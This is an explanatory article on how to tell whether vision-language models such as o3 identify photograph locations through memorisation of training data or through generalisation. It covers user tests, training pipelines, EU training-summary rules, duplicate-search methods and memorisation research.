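# Memorisation or generalisation: how to tell when a vision-language model identifies a photograph it should not have seen

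## A correct answer about a private photograph, and what could explain it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on VLMs. People use them to read documents and describe pictures, and for geolocation, which means working out where someone took a photograph. Sometimes a VLM names the right place even though the owner never published the photograph and it shows no sign or famous building.

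A correct answer about a private photograph could come from memorisation, meaning that it depends on a particular training example, such as a copy of that photograph, and the model would probably get it wrong without that example. It could also come from generalisation, in which case a model trained on similar data without that example would answer just as well. The difference matters to people who post holiday pictures, because a model that generalises can also answer correctly about pictures they have not taken yet. It also matters to researchers who test models on photographs and need to know whether a high score measures skill. The developers of the leading models do not publish their training sets (all the images and texts used at any stage of building the model), so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence.

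### The beach photograph and Alexander's six pictures

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave OpenAI's model o3, released about two weeks earlier, a picture of her son on a beach. A casual viewer would see sand, waves and a grey sky. o3 correctly named Marina State Beach on Monterey Bay in California. In her article for Vox, reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *AI can now stalk you with just a single vacation photo* (2025), Piper concedes that ChatGPT "doesn't always get it on the first try" but doesn't say how many times it missed. In a comment to the press, quoted in PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025), OpenAI listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among the model's uses and described privacy safeguards, but did not explain how the model identifies locations.

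o3's own explanation, which leaned on things like the colour of the sand, convinced few people. Readers suspected a trick. The image file might have carried metadata, the hidden record that a camera writes into a file and that often includes GPS coordinates. ChatGPT might have kept Piper's home region from earlier conversations, or inferred it from her internet address.

The blogger Scott Alexander tested these suspicions in May 2025 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. (GeoGuessr is an online game in which players guess the location of a random Google Street View scene.) One of his pictures was a Street View frame, and the rest were old personal photographs that, by his account, are not available online. He pasted a screenshot of each picture into Microsoft Paint and saved it again, which removes the original metadata. He also mirrored every picture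 left to right to make them harder to match with Street View data. Only one came from within a thousand miles of where he was, so his internet address would have been little help in locating them.

| Picture | True location | o3's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain (Street View) | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | Llano Estacado, Texas/New Mexico; when pressed, a point west of Muleshoe, Texas | Right region, which measures about 300 by 100 miles; the point was about 110 miles off |
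| Rocks with the flag of an imaginary country | Kala Pattar, a few miles north of Gorak Shep, Nepal | "Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep, ±8 km" | Right |
| College dorm room, about 2005 | Sonoma State University, California | A large US public university, for instance Ohio State; about 2000–2007 | Wrong place, right period |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest, then England, then Wisconsin | Wrong |
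| Close-up of brown river water, 2008 | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi; the Mekong came fourth | Wrong |
| The house to which the lawn belonged | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota, with about 10% on Michigan or Ontario | Wrong |

Alexander ran the river picture again in a new window and told o3 that it was from 2008. This time o3 ranked the Mekong first, but its chosen spot, near Phnom Penh, was more than a thousand miles from the real one. He also looked up the Minnesota street that o3 had named for the house, which looked uncannily like his old neighbourhood.

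He concluded that Piper's result was "neither cheating nor coincidence". That is a firm conclusion to draw from six pictures, of which o3 placed one precisely and one roughly. But the failures suggest that o3 wasn't reading coordinates from the files, since it would then have located the dorm room and the house as easily as the Himalayan rocks.

Alexander used a prompt of roughly a thousand words that Piper had built up by asking o3 how it could have avoided each mistake. It instructed the model to list what it could see, name five candidate regions and then try to disprove its favourite. Piper thought the prompt improved the results considerably. But when the software engineer Sean Goedecke later tested it on 200 public photographs in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, o3's median error was 102 km with Piper's prompt and 83 km with a plain one-line request. The wording of the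 prompt therefore probably does not explain the beach result.

o3 is now a historical model. On 6,000 public Flickr photographs, without web search, metadata or tools, the best model in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had a median error of 37 km and placed nearly a quarter of the pictures within 1 km, whereas top-ranked GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 km on Street View scenes.

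### How a vision-language model is built and trained

A typical VLM has three parts. The first is the vision encoder, a neural network that divides the image into small squares (a 336 by 336 pixel image gives 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels) and computes for each square a long list of numbers that reflects what is in the square and around it. The second is a connecting layer, usually a small network, that converts these lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The third is the language model, which takes the converted image and the user's question as a single sequence and produces the answer one word or part of a word at a time.

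The model keeps what it learned from training in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It does not look the photograph up in a store of pictures, but it could still have memorised it, because weights can retain particular training examples.

Developers usually train the parts in stages, and each stage has its own data:

- **Vision encoder.** The developer collects a very large number of images from the web together with their captions. In one common method, training adjusts the encoder until the numbers for each picture lie close to the numbers for its own caption and far from those for other captions. If a trekker posted a photograph with the caption "Kala Pattar, Nepal", this is where the look of those rocks could become tied to the name.
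- **Language model.** This part learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Travel diaries and guidebooks are enough to teach it that Gorak Shep lies on the way to Everest Base Camp, without a single picture.
- **Connecting layer.** The developer trains it on images with captions, often while holding the other two parts fixed, so that the encoder's output becomes usable to the language model.
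- **Joint training and fine-tuning.** Most or all of the model then trains on web pages that mix text and images, and on sample questions about pictures with good answers.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that scored well.

Some developers train one network on images and text together from the start, and the companies behind the leading models say little about how they train them. Whatever the design, a photograph can enter training at one point and the words that name its location at another.

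The last stage in the list may matter a good deal for geolocation. Daniel Kang, one of the readers quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr, since a computer can check the answers automatically and the supply of examples is enormous. If so, the beach result would be ordinary expertise gained through practice. Alexander found the idea plausible but pointed to a public benchmark, DeepGuessr, on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as the reasoning models, though he would expect those two to have had less training of this kind. OpenAI has not settled the matter, and practice at the game could help a model generalise as well as let it memorise Street View scenes.

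### What outsiders can find out about the training set

The obvious way to check a suspicious answer is to look for the photograph in the training set. Membership, meaning whether a particular image was in that set, is a yes-or-no fact, but for most commercial models only the developer can look it up. The model's weights contain no index of its training images, so asking the chatbot can't replace that check.

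Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary must cover every stage of training. For images, the provider ticks one of three size ranges, the highest being "more than 1 billion". The provider must also name the large public datasets it used, describe the rest in general terms, and list the top 10% of the internet domains it crawled, ranked by amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies.

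The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began. These include o3, the model that started the argument, so it may remain undocumented for some time.

A complete summary would still not show whether a particular photograph was in the training set. The European Commission does not require details of specific works, reasoning that the Act asks only for a summary and that providers have trade secrets to protect. The AI Office will not check whether a particular item went into a model either. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given domain, but this is voluntary. Even if a provider confirms that it scraped a website, a particular picture on it may have been filtered out.

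OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of what outsiders are told about training data. OpenAI selects the largest size range for images and says they came from publicly available sources, partnerships and synthetic generation. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which it lists as a source of text. It describes the sites it crawled by category, such as "community and general-interest sites". OpenAI also states that it may train on what individuals submit through products such as ChatGPT, including images, subject to their privacy settings. A photograph that its owner has shared only with a chatbot could therefore have entered a later model's training set.

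Other companies are no more specific. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in January 2026. There were more by the start of enforcement, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. Most of those that used datasets such as Common Crawl had also left out the version, which an outsider would need to search the right pages. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, plus 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. The lab grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

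The most useful detail in these documents for this question is the model's training cutoff, the date after which its developer collected no more training data. A photograph taken after the cutoff cannot have been in the training set, though older pictures of the same place may have been. If the photograph was taken before the cutoff, its date doesn't show whether it was in the training set.

Even the training cutoff can be unclear. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI gives a crawling period that ends around May 2026 and adds that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release. AI Accountability Lab criticises similar wording from Anthropic because a statement about some of the data sets no firm limit on the rest. It is safer to count from the model's release date and check that the developer has not updated the model since. The pictures from 2025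 are no longer a clean test of current models, because Piper and Alexander both put theirs on the internet.

### The rival explanations

A side channel is any route by which information reaches the model other than through the pixels. Readers who suspected one had good reason. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had to switch off ChatGPT's memory before his test to stop o3 from drawing on earlier conversations. He then gave it a street scene from El Granada, California. o3 chose Cambria, about 200 miles away, and offered the El Granada area as its second guess. This seemed impressive until Willison discovered that ChatGPT had given o3 his rough location. He repeated the test with pictures from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, stripped of metadata, and o3 again gave convincing answers. His tests show that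 a side channel can be open without the user's knowledge, and that o3's performance did not depend on this one.

The user's words can also reveal the location. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave five more recent models a true but imprecise hint of the form "I took this photo near X". When the picture was hard to interpret, the models' typical answer was as far from the true location as the hint was, which suggests that they were repeating the hint.

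The table sets out the possible explanations for o3's best result, the rocks in Nepal, and marks how far Alexander's precautions deal with each.

| Explanation | What would have happened | Do the precautions exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Side channel: metadata | The file contained coordinates or a place name | Yes |
| Side channel: account history or internet address | Earlier chats or Alexander's whereabouts pointed to Nepal | Largely. He had given o3 no reason to connect him with Nepal and was far away, but he does not report switching memory off |
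| Side channel: web search | o3 found similar pictures or descriptions online during the conversation | No. The prompt allowed searches once the user approved, and he does not report disabling them |
| The same image in training | The training set contained this photograph or a near-duplicate (a resized, cropped or lightly edited copy) | Only if he is right that no copy was ever online. For the Street View plain, no |
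| Other pictures of the same place in training | Other trekkers' photographs had taught the model what Kala Pattar looks like | No |
| General visual cues | The rock, the light and the trodden path resembled the high Himalaya | No |
| Lucky guess | o3 named a famous spot and happened to be right | No. One picture cannot exclude it |

Mirroring the pictures adds limited protection. It defeats a search for an identical file, but a network can learn to treat a scene and its mirror image alike, and developers of image models often flip training pictures for that purpose.

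A lucky guess is more plausible if the guesser uses clues in the photograph than if it picks a point at random. A random point on the Earth's land surface would fall within 8 km of a given location about once in 740,000 tries. A reader called Rappatoni pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* that a person who plants a flag among bare rocks in that part of the world, and photographs it, is quite likely to be near Everest, and that Everest Base Camp lies about 3 km north-east of Gorak Shep. On this view, o3 needed to recognise only the general region and could infer the rest from common knowledge about tourists. Alexander replied that o3's reasoning concerned the trail, not the camp itself. He then tried two more mountains. o3 correctly placed a vague picture on the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It mistook a close-up from Mount Olympus in Greece for a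 limestone trail in the American Midwest, and when given the full photograph, it named Olympus as its third guess.

Other readers ran their own tests, with mixed results. In the most thorough, a reader writing as Disordered Fermion used ten personal photographs, cleared of metadata in the same way as Alexander's. o3 identified a resort in Costa Rica and a state park in Maryland, came within about 1 km in Jerusalem once pressed for detail, and missed a factory in Detroit by 3 km. Its other six guesses were wrong by between 230 km and 10,500 km, the largest error being for a scene in central Illinois that it placed in Japan. Another reader tried a mountain landscape from Kyrgyzstan, which o3 placed in Colorado. Disordered Fermion concluded that o3 does well at tourist destinations, of which many photographs exist, and Alexander thought this the best rule of thumb anyone had offered. It fits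 o3's success with Marina State Beach, Kala Pattar and Fuji, and its failure with the house in Michigan.

The rule favours the explanation that o3 had trained on other pictures of the same place, but does not prove it. Places that are often photographed are also often written about, so the language model will have more text about them, and they are safer guesses. o3 identified the region of the plain on the Texas border, which attracts few tourists, but missed the spot by about 110 miles. That is roughly the error one would expect if it inferred the location from grass, sky and flat land, and a large error for a model that had memorised the Street View frame and its coordinates. The error on the Michigan house also suggests inference, since o3 placed it on a street in Minnesota that looks very much like the right one. But o3 missed the exact location in both cases, so they do not show whether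 it reached its exact answers, at Marina and Kala Pattar, by the same means.

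## What counts as having seen an image before

o3 could have trained on other people's pictures of Marina State Beach or Kala Pattar without having trained on Piper's or Alexander's own photographs. People say that a model has "seen it before" whether it trained on the photograph itself or only on other pictures of the place. Exposure is a wider term that covers any contact during training with the photograph, a copy of it, pictures that resemble it, or text about the place.

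### Five levels of exposure

Exposure has five levels, from closest to most remote. The table applies them to an unpublished photograph of bare rocks that o3 correctly identified as Kala Pattar, a trekking spot in Nepal.

| Level of exposure | What the training set contains | Does "never published" exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | The photograph itself, byte for byte | Yes |
| Near-duplicate | A resized, cropped, recompressed or lightly edited copy | Yes |
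| Same scene | Other trekkers' photographs of the same rocks | No |
| Same kind of place | Photographs of bare rock and trodden paths elsewhere in the high Himalaya | No |
| Text | Guidebooks, diaries and captions about Kala Pattar | No |

An owner who never published a photograph can therefore rule out only the same file and a near-duplicate, and only if no copy reached a developer another way, such as through a friend's public album or an upload to a chatbot. The owner cannot control what other people photograph or write.

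Near-duplicates come from the same original photograph, while other pictures of the same scene were taken separately, however similar they look. If two trekkers stand side by side and press the shutter at the same moment, neither photograph is a copy of the other. But if only one is published and a model trains on it, the model has had nearly all the information in the other, and its answer about the unpublished photograph could rest on that single example.

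The text that accompanied an image in training also matters. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) distinguishes training sets that contain only a test image from those that also contain its label. In geolocation, the label is a place name or a pair of coordinates. A photograph of Kala Pattar captioned "day nine, exhausted" can teach a model what the rocks look like but not where they are. The model would have to learn the location from another source, perhaps another trekker's photograph with a caption that names the place.

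### Three hard cases

Suppose a trekker took a photograph at Kala Pattar this morning. Its date rules out the first two levels of exposure for any existing model. The other three are all likely, because many people walk up that hill and post pictures of it. We can't tell from the model's answer which of them mattered. If the trekker pointed the camera away from the usual view, the picture may share no visible object with any picture in the training set. The closest exposure would then be to the same kind of place, even if the training set includes other pictures taken from the same hill.

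The Street View frame of an empty plain on the Texas border is harder to classify. Google has published it, so any of the five levels is possible. Each screenshot of a Street View scene is a new file with its own size and compression, so the training set is unlikely to contain an identical file, but it could well contain a near-duplicate. It could also contain frames from a few metres further down the road. Those would look almost the same, but so might a frame from a different road fifty miles away, which makes resemblance a poor guide to whether two pictures of an empty plain show the same place. A model could probably give the exact point only if it had trained on a picture from that stretch of road together with its position.

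New weather can make a famous landmark look very different. For example, a photograph taken after a model's release might show the Eiffel Tower under orange dust from the Sahara. The training set contains many pictures of the tower and some of orange skies over other cities, but perhaps none that combine them. The model has therefore seen the tower but not this photograph. Identifying the location takes some generalisation, because the model has to recognise the tower in unfamiliar light, but it doesn't require working out the location from clues.

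### How researchers search an open training set

If a training set is public, researchers can look for overlap directly. Much of this work uses LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. That is too many to check by eye, so researchers reduce each image to a form that a computer can compare quickly.

The simplest tool is a file hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's bytes. Identical files have identical hashes, and a computer can look up one hash among billions almost instantly. But changing a single pixel, or just re-saving the picture as a JPEG, produces a completely different hash, so this method finds only exact copies. It would have missed every screenshot that Alexander re-saved in Paint.

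A perceptual hash can still match an image after someone resizes or recompresses the file, because it records the coarse pattern of light and dark, which usually changes little. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model's developers used such hashes to remove benchmark images (images from standard tests) from their training data. They reduced each image to 64 bits and listed the positions of the 1s. They treated two images as duplicates if their lists shared more than 95% of the positions that appeared in either. They counted 3,459 samples in the open dataset Infinity OneVision that duplicated images from the benchmark MMBench.

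The developers write that their method also finds partial crops and local edits, which seems optimistic. In a perceptual hash of this kind, about half of the bits are normally ones. If each image has 32 ones and a crop moves just one of them, their lists of positions share 31 out of 33, or 94%, and the pair no longer counts as a duplicate.

The most flexible method compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a whole image, in such a way that images with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats two lists *a* and *b* as arrows and compares their directions:

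cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of the arrow, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and two identical images score 1. If embeddings had only two numbers, the images (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. For a test image *t*, the search looks for its nearest neighbour, the training image with the highest score:

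*s*(*t*) = the maximum of cos(*f*(*t*), *f*(*x*)) over all training images *x*

where *f* is the network that computes the embeddings. If *s*(*t*) is above a chosen threshold, the researchers flag *t* as a duplicate.

How many copies a search finds depends heavily on that threshold. Ramos and colleagues tested theirs on 31,783 photographs from Flickr, with embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. They altered 5,000 of the photographs by flipping, rotating, cropping, blurring, shrinking or recolouring them, and searched for the originals. With a threshold of 0.98, the search found every unaltered photograph but only 8% of the altered copies. With 0.95, it found 16% of the altered copies and wrongly matched about one in five million pairs of different photographs. They chose strict thresholds because they preferred missing copies to reporting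 false ones. Some of their alterations, such as inverting all the colours, are rare on the web, so the search probably does better on ordinary copies.

Other researchers have chosen very different thresholds. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) used 0.95 with SSCD, a network built to detect copies. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which presents a model for searching images in Vietnamese, used the same network with a threshold of 0.8. At that level, 401 of the 558 test images in one Vietnamese dataset had a near-duplicate in the training set, though some might not have counted at 0.95. *DataComp* (2023) used another network and a threshold of about 0.604, chosen to find as many true copies as possible without removing too many other images. A similarity of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a claim that a training set contains no duplicates is hard to judge without knowing the network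 and the threshold.

A high similarity score between two image embeddings doesn't prove that one image is a copy of the other. The pairs that Ramos and colleagues classify as near-identical are often separate photographs of the same person or object in different poses. An embedding search therefore tends to mix near-duplicates with other pictures of the same scene. Image searches also miss text sources, such as guidebooks.

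### Whether overlap raises a model's score

These searches regularly find contamination, meaning test items or their answers in the training set. Ramos and colleagues found matches in LAION-400M for between 1.8% and 10.7% of the test images from five well-known datasets. One of these was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labelled by the object they show. The researchers then tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. It named the object correctly in 67.65% of the photographs with a match and in 53.54% of those without one.

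The matches may not have caused that gap. Pictures that circulate widely on the web may also tend to show typical objects in plain view, which would be easier for a model to identify anyway. A second test examines the cause more directly by using inconsistent labels. ImageNet contains some pictures in two nearly identical versions, one for training and one for testing, and the labels of the two versions often disagree. Two networks trained on ImageNet gave the expected answer for about 96% of such test pictures when the labels agreed, but for only 31–32% when they disagreed. This drop would be expected if the networks repeated the label they had learned from the training version. But a picture with two different labels is probably ambiguous, so accuracy might have been low even without memorisation.

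Removing the overlap and training again is a more direct test. Wiedmann and colleagues trained small VLMs on four open datasets, then removed every training image that matched an image in any of 66 benchmarks and retrained. In their own dataset, FineVision, 1.02% of the images matched, and the average score on 11 benchmarks fell by 1.6 percentage points. In the three older datasets, between 2.15% and 3.05% matched, and scores fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points. The overlap had raised the scores, but the models kept most of their performance without it.

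They still left the flagged images in the released version of FineVision, because a match is "not a definitive indicator" of contamination. Their search also covered only one stage of training. The vision encoder in their models, SigLIP2, had already been trained on other images, which they did not search.

### Retraining CLIP without the closest pictures

Removing near-duplicates still leaves the more remote levels of exposure. The best evidence on those comes from a series of experiments with CLIP in which the researchers could control the training data. The models were small by current standards, and they named objects rather than places.

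CLIP did well on ImageNet-Sketch, a test of about 50,000 sketches of the objects in ImageNet, whereas networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs did badly. CLIP might have learned to generalise from photographs to sketches, or LAION might simply have contained many similar sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), the first paper in the series.

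CLIP named sketches more accurately when LAION-400M contained similar images. It correctly named 35% of the sketches whose nearest neighbour in the dataset was distant, with a similarity of 0.38, and 69% of those with a duplicate there. But near-duplicates were too rare to explain CLIP's overall accuracy of 49%. Only 3.1% of the sketches had one, so even if CLIP had named all of these correctly purely because of the copies, they would account for about 3 of those 49 points.

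Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed a much wider range of similar images. For each sketch, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was. The remaining images were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet's were. They did the same for five other test sets and trained a new CLIP model each time. To save computing time, they started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images, from which they had already removed redundant ones. They also added ImageNet's training photographs. The table shows the share of correct answers on three of the tests.

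| Training set | Images removed | Photographs (ImageNet) | Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | None | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Without images close to the test photographs | 0.4 million | 68.62% | 49.58% | 72.74% |
| Without images close to the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Without images close to the renditions | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
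| Without images close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. The researchers estimated that a network trained on ImageNet alone, and equally good at photographs, would reach only about 14%. They concluded that highly similar images explain just a small part of CLIP's success. The contrast looks smaller against an actual ImageNet network in their comparison, which scored 28% on sketches, though it was also better at photographs, with 77%.

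The researchers could not guarantee that they had removed every similar image from the training set. They also pointed out that, for a test sketch of a dog, their method removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals.

A year later, several of the same researchers re-examined the reduced training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures. The paper distinguishes sample contamination, where the training set contains copies of test images, from domain contamination, where it contains different images in the same style. The 2023 experiment had dealt only with the copies and the closest lookalikes.

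This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from renditions. They used the classifier to assemble a training set of 57 million images, almost all photographs, and to clean the test sets, some of which contained images of the wrong type. A CLIP model trained on this set named 17.81% of the test renditions correctly. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, that figure rose to 40.78%, while accuracy on photographs fell only slightly, from 39.72% to 38.97%.

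The researchers write that their result "directly challenges" the 2023 paper. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to drawings had come from training on other drawings. Some of it was real, however, because accuracy was still higher than guessing would have given, which was less than 1%.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) then varied the training mixture more finely in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models on photographs plus different selections of other images, and tested them all on the same sketches.

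| Images in training | Correct answers on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects that were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the objects in the test | 44.3% |

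Variety in the training images helped even when none were sketches, but the models did best after training on sketches of the objects in the test. Surprisingly, training on sketches of other objects sometimes slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut. If the only sketches in training show cats and chairs, for instance, the model may treat every sketch as a cat or a chair. When they used training sketches of objects that the test did not offer as answers, the shortcut no longer produced wrong answers, and accuracy rose.

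If places work in the same way, deleting one photograph and its near-duplicates from the training set would usually make little difference to a model's answer about that photograph, but deleting all photographs of the same kind of place could make a large difference. A similar shortcut may exist in geolocation. A model whose training pictures of bare, high-altitude rock came mostly from Nepal might assign any such rock to Nepal, and would then be right about Kala Pattar without having recognised it.

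### Two views of the same place

The CLIP experiments don't isolate exposure to another photograph of the same scene. *AcrossPlace* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of street-level pictures from 23 cities, seems at first to fill that gap because it includes several pictures of each place. A VLM described one picture, and other models then had to use the description to find the right place among pictures of many places.

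The key comparison covered 1,349 places, each with one description and one picture. The models first searched through the pictures that the VLM had described, and then through independent pictures of the same places from different panoramas. The two pictures of each place usually faced almost the same direction (the median difference was 10 degrees), but the median gap in time between them was 46 months.

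The main model was a version of SigLIP2, an image and text encoder similar to CLIP, that Li and colleagues had trained further on recognising places. Its first choice was correct for 19.69% of the descriptions when it searched the described pictures, and for 12.31% when it searched the independent ones. Without the further training, SigLIP2 scored 5.71% and 4.89%, a difference within the margin of error. BLIP, an older model that had no further training on places, scored 7.78% and 3.48%.

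Li and colleagues kept all the test places out of the further training, so at that stage the model had trained on neither the described pictures nor the independent ones. The fall from 19.69% to 12.31% therefore can't be due to training on the exact picture at that stage, though either kind might have been in SigLIP2's original training set, which they did not check. A simpler explanation is that a description fits the picture it came from, including things that may be gone four years later, such as scaffolding or a parked van. When a reviewer checked 240 descriptions from a related part of the benchmark, only 148 had clear support in the independent picture.

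The benchmark therefore measures how well a match carries over from one view of a place to another. To measure exposure, researchers would have to train a model on one view of some places and no views of others, then test it on new views of both groups. Even so, the main model lost more than a third of its correct matches when the photographs were taken a few years apart with the camera turned slightly, which is a reason not to treat another photograph of the same scene as equivalent to a copy.

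### Captions that name the location

Text about a place is the hardest kind of exposure to trace, because it can appear without a picture. Captions are the easiest such text to study. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, looked for location information inside 18 models, some trained on images alone and others on images with text. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts latitude and longitude from the numbers a model computes for a picture. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average location.

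Models trained with text generally did better. The clearest comparison is between two models trained on the same images. MetaCLIP-huge, which also used the captions, had an average R² of 0.486. Web-SSL DINO-7B, which used only the images, reached 0.327 although it is more than ten times as large. A model can evidently learn a good deal from images alone about how places differ in appearance, and more with captions.

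Most of the test pictures came from a Flickr collection that is older than all 18 models, so the models may have trained on them. Many of the pictures have captions that mention the location. To see whether these captions explained the result, Locatelli and colleagues removed pictures from their sample of 200,000 if the caption contained coordinates (17 pictures) or the name of a country (17,634 pictures), then repeated the measurement. No model's R² fell by more than 0.025 in any group of pictures, and R² rose for street scenes.

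Locatelli and colleagues removed pictures with a country or coordinates in the caption from their own test, but they could not remove them from the models' training data. A picture with the caption "Kyoto in autumn" stayed in the test because the caption names no country. A model could also have learned what a street looks like from a removed picture and then recognised the same street in one that stayed. The check still makes it unlikely that the result depended on the test pictures they removed. In the main text they conclude that memorisation is "not the only reason" for the differences between models, and the evidence supports that. They go further in the appendix and suggest that exact memorisation of captions is not the reason, which would be hard to establish without retraining the models.

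## How memorisation and generalisation are defined

The usual formal definition of memorisation compares models trained on a particular example with models trained without it. A model can have memorised a picture in this sense without being able to reproduce it.

### The counterfactual score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison into a number. Take a training set *S* and one example in it, an image *x* with its correct label. In geolocation, the label would be the name of a place. The memorisation score of the example is

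mem(*x*) = P(correct on *x*, after training on *S*) − P(correct on *x*, after training on *S* without *x*)

The score uses probabilities because training involves chance. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs on the same training set can produce models that give different answers. In principle, a researcher would train many models with the photograph and many without it, and count how often each group is right.

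Suppose that the photograph shows the Eiffel Tower. Models trained with it name the tower 90% of the time, and models trained without it 85% of the time, so the score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The photograph makes little difference because the training set contains thousands of others of the tower. Now suppose that the photograph shows a bare hillside and its caption names the nearest village. Models trained with it name the village 90% of the time, and models trained without it 10% of the time, so the score is 0.80. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, only the village name counts as memorised.

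Both photographs were in the training set, and the finished model scores 90% on each, so neither membership nor accuracy is enough to show memorisation. Someone who has only the finished model cannot know what the other models would have answered.

Copies of a photograph can make its score misleadingly low. If the hillside photograph is in the training set twice, perhaps from the photographer's blog and from Flickr, removing one copy leaves the other, and accuracy stays close to 90%. Each copy then scores about 0, although the model would fail if both copies were removed. To avoid this, researchers have to remove near-duplicates together.

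Feldman shows that the average score equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training examples and its accuracy on new ones. A classifier that is right about every training image and 70% of new images would have an average score of about 0.30. Gaps of that size are common. Image and text classifiers typically reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data and often only 50–80% on new data.

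For a dataset of 50,000 images, measuring each image's score separately would take millions of training runs to keep the typical error of each estimate below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced the number of runs by using the same collection of models to estimate every image's score. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so any given image was missing from about 30% of the models. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 models.

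About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual pictures and mislabelled ones. When Feldman and Zhang trained without that 32%, accuracy on test images fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. The memorised images had therefore helped the models classify pictures they had never trained on.

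### Why a good model may need to memorise

People often treat memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. Feldman argues that a model may have to memorise rare examples in order to generalise well. The argument goes as follows:

1. A label such as "bird" covers many kinds of picture: different species, close-ups, birds in foliage, birds in the sky. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare. This is a long-tailed distribution.
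2. A model often cannot deal with a rare kind of picture until it has trained on at least one example.
3. In any training set drawn from such a distribution, many kinds appear exactly once.
4. Some of these single examples represent kinds that will turn up again. Others are freaks or have wrong labels, and memorising them brings no significant benefit.
5. From one example, a learning algorithm cannot tell which it has. If it ignores all single examples, it loses the useful ones, so the best policy is to memorise them all.

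Feldman illustrates how failing to fit rare examples increases error, using a distribution in which the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples would be the only one of their kind. The best achievable error rate would be about 15%, and a learner that failed to fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

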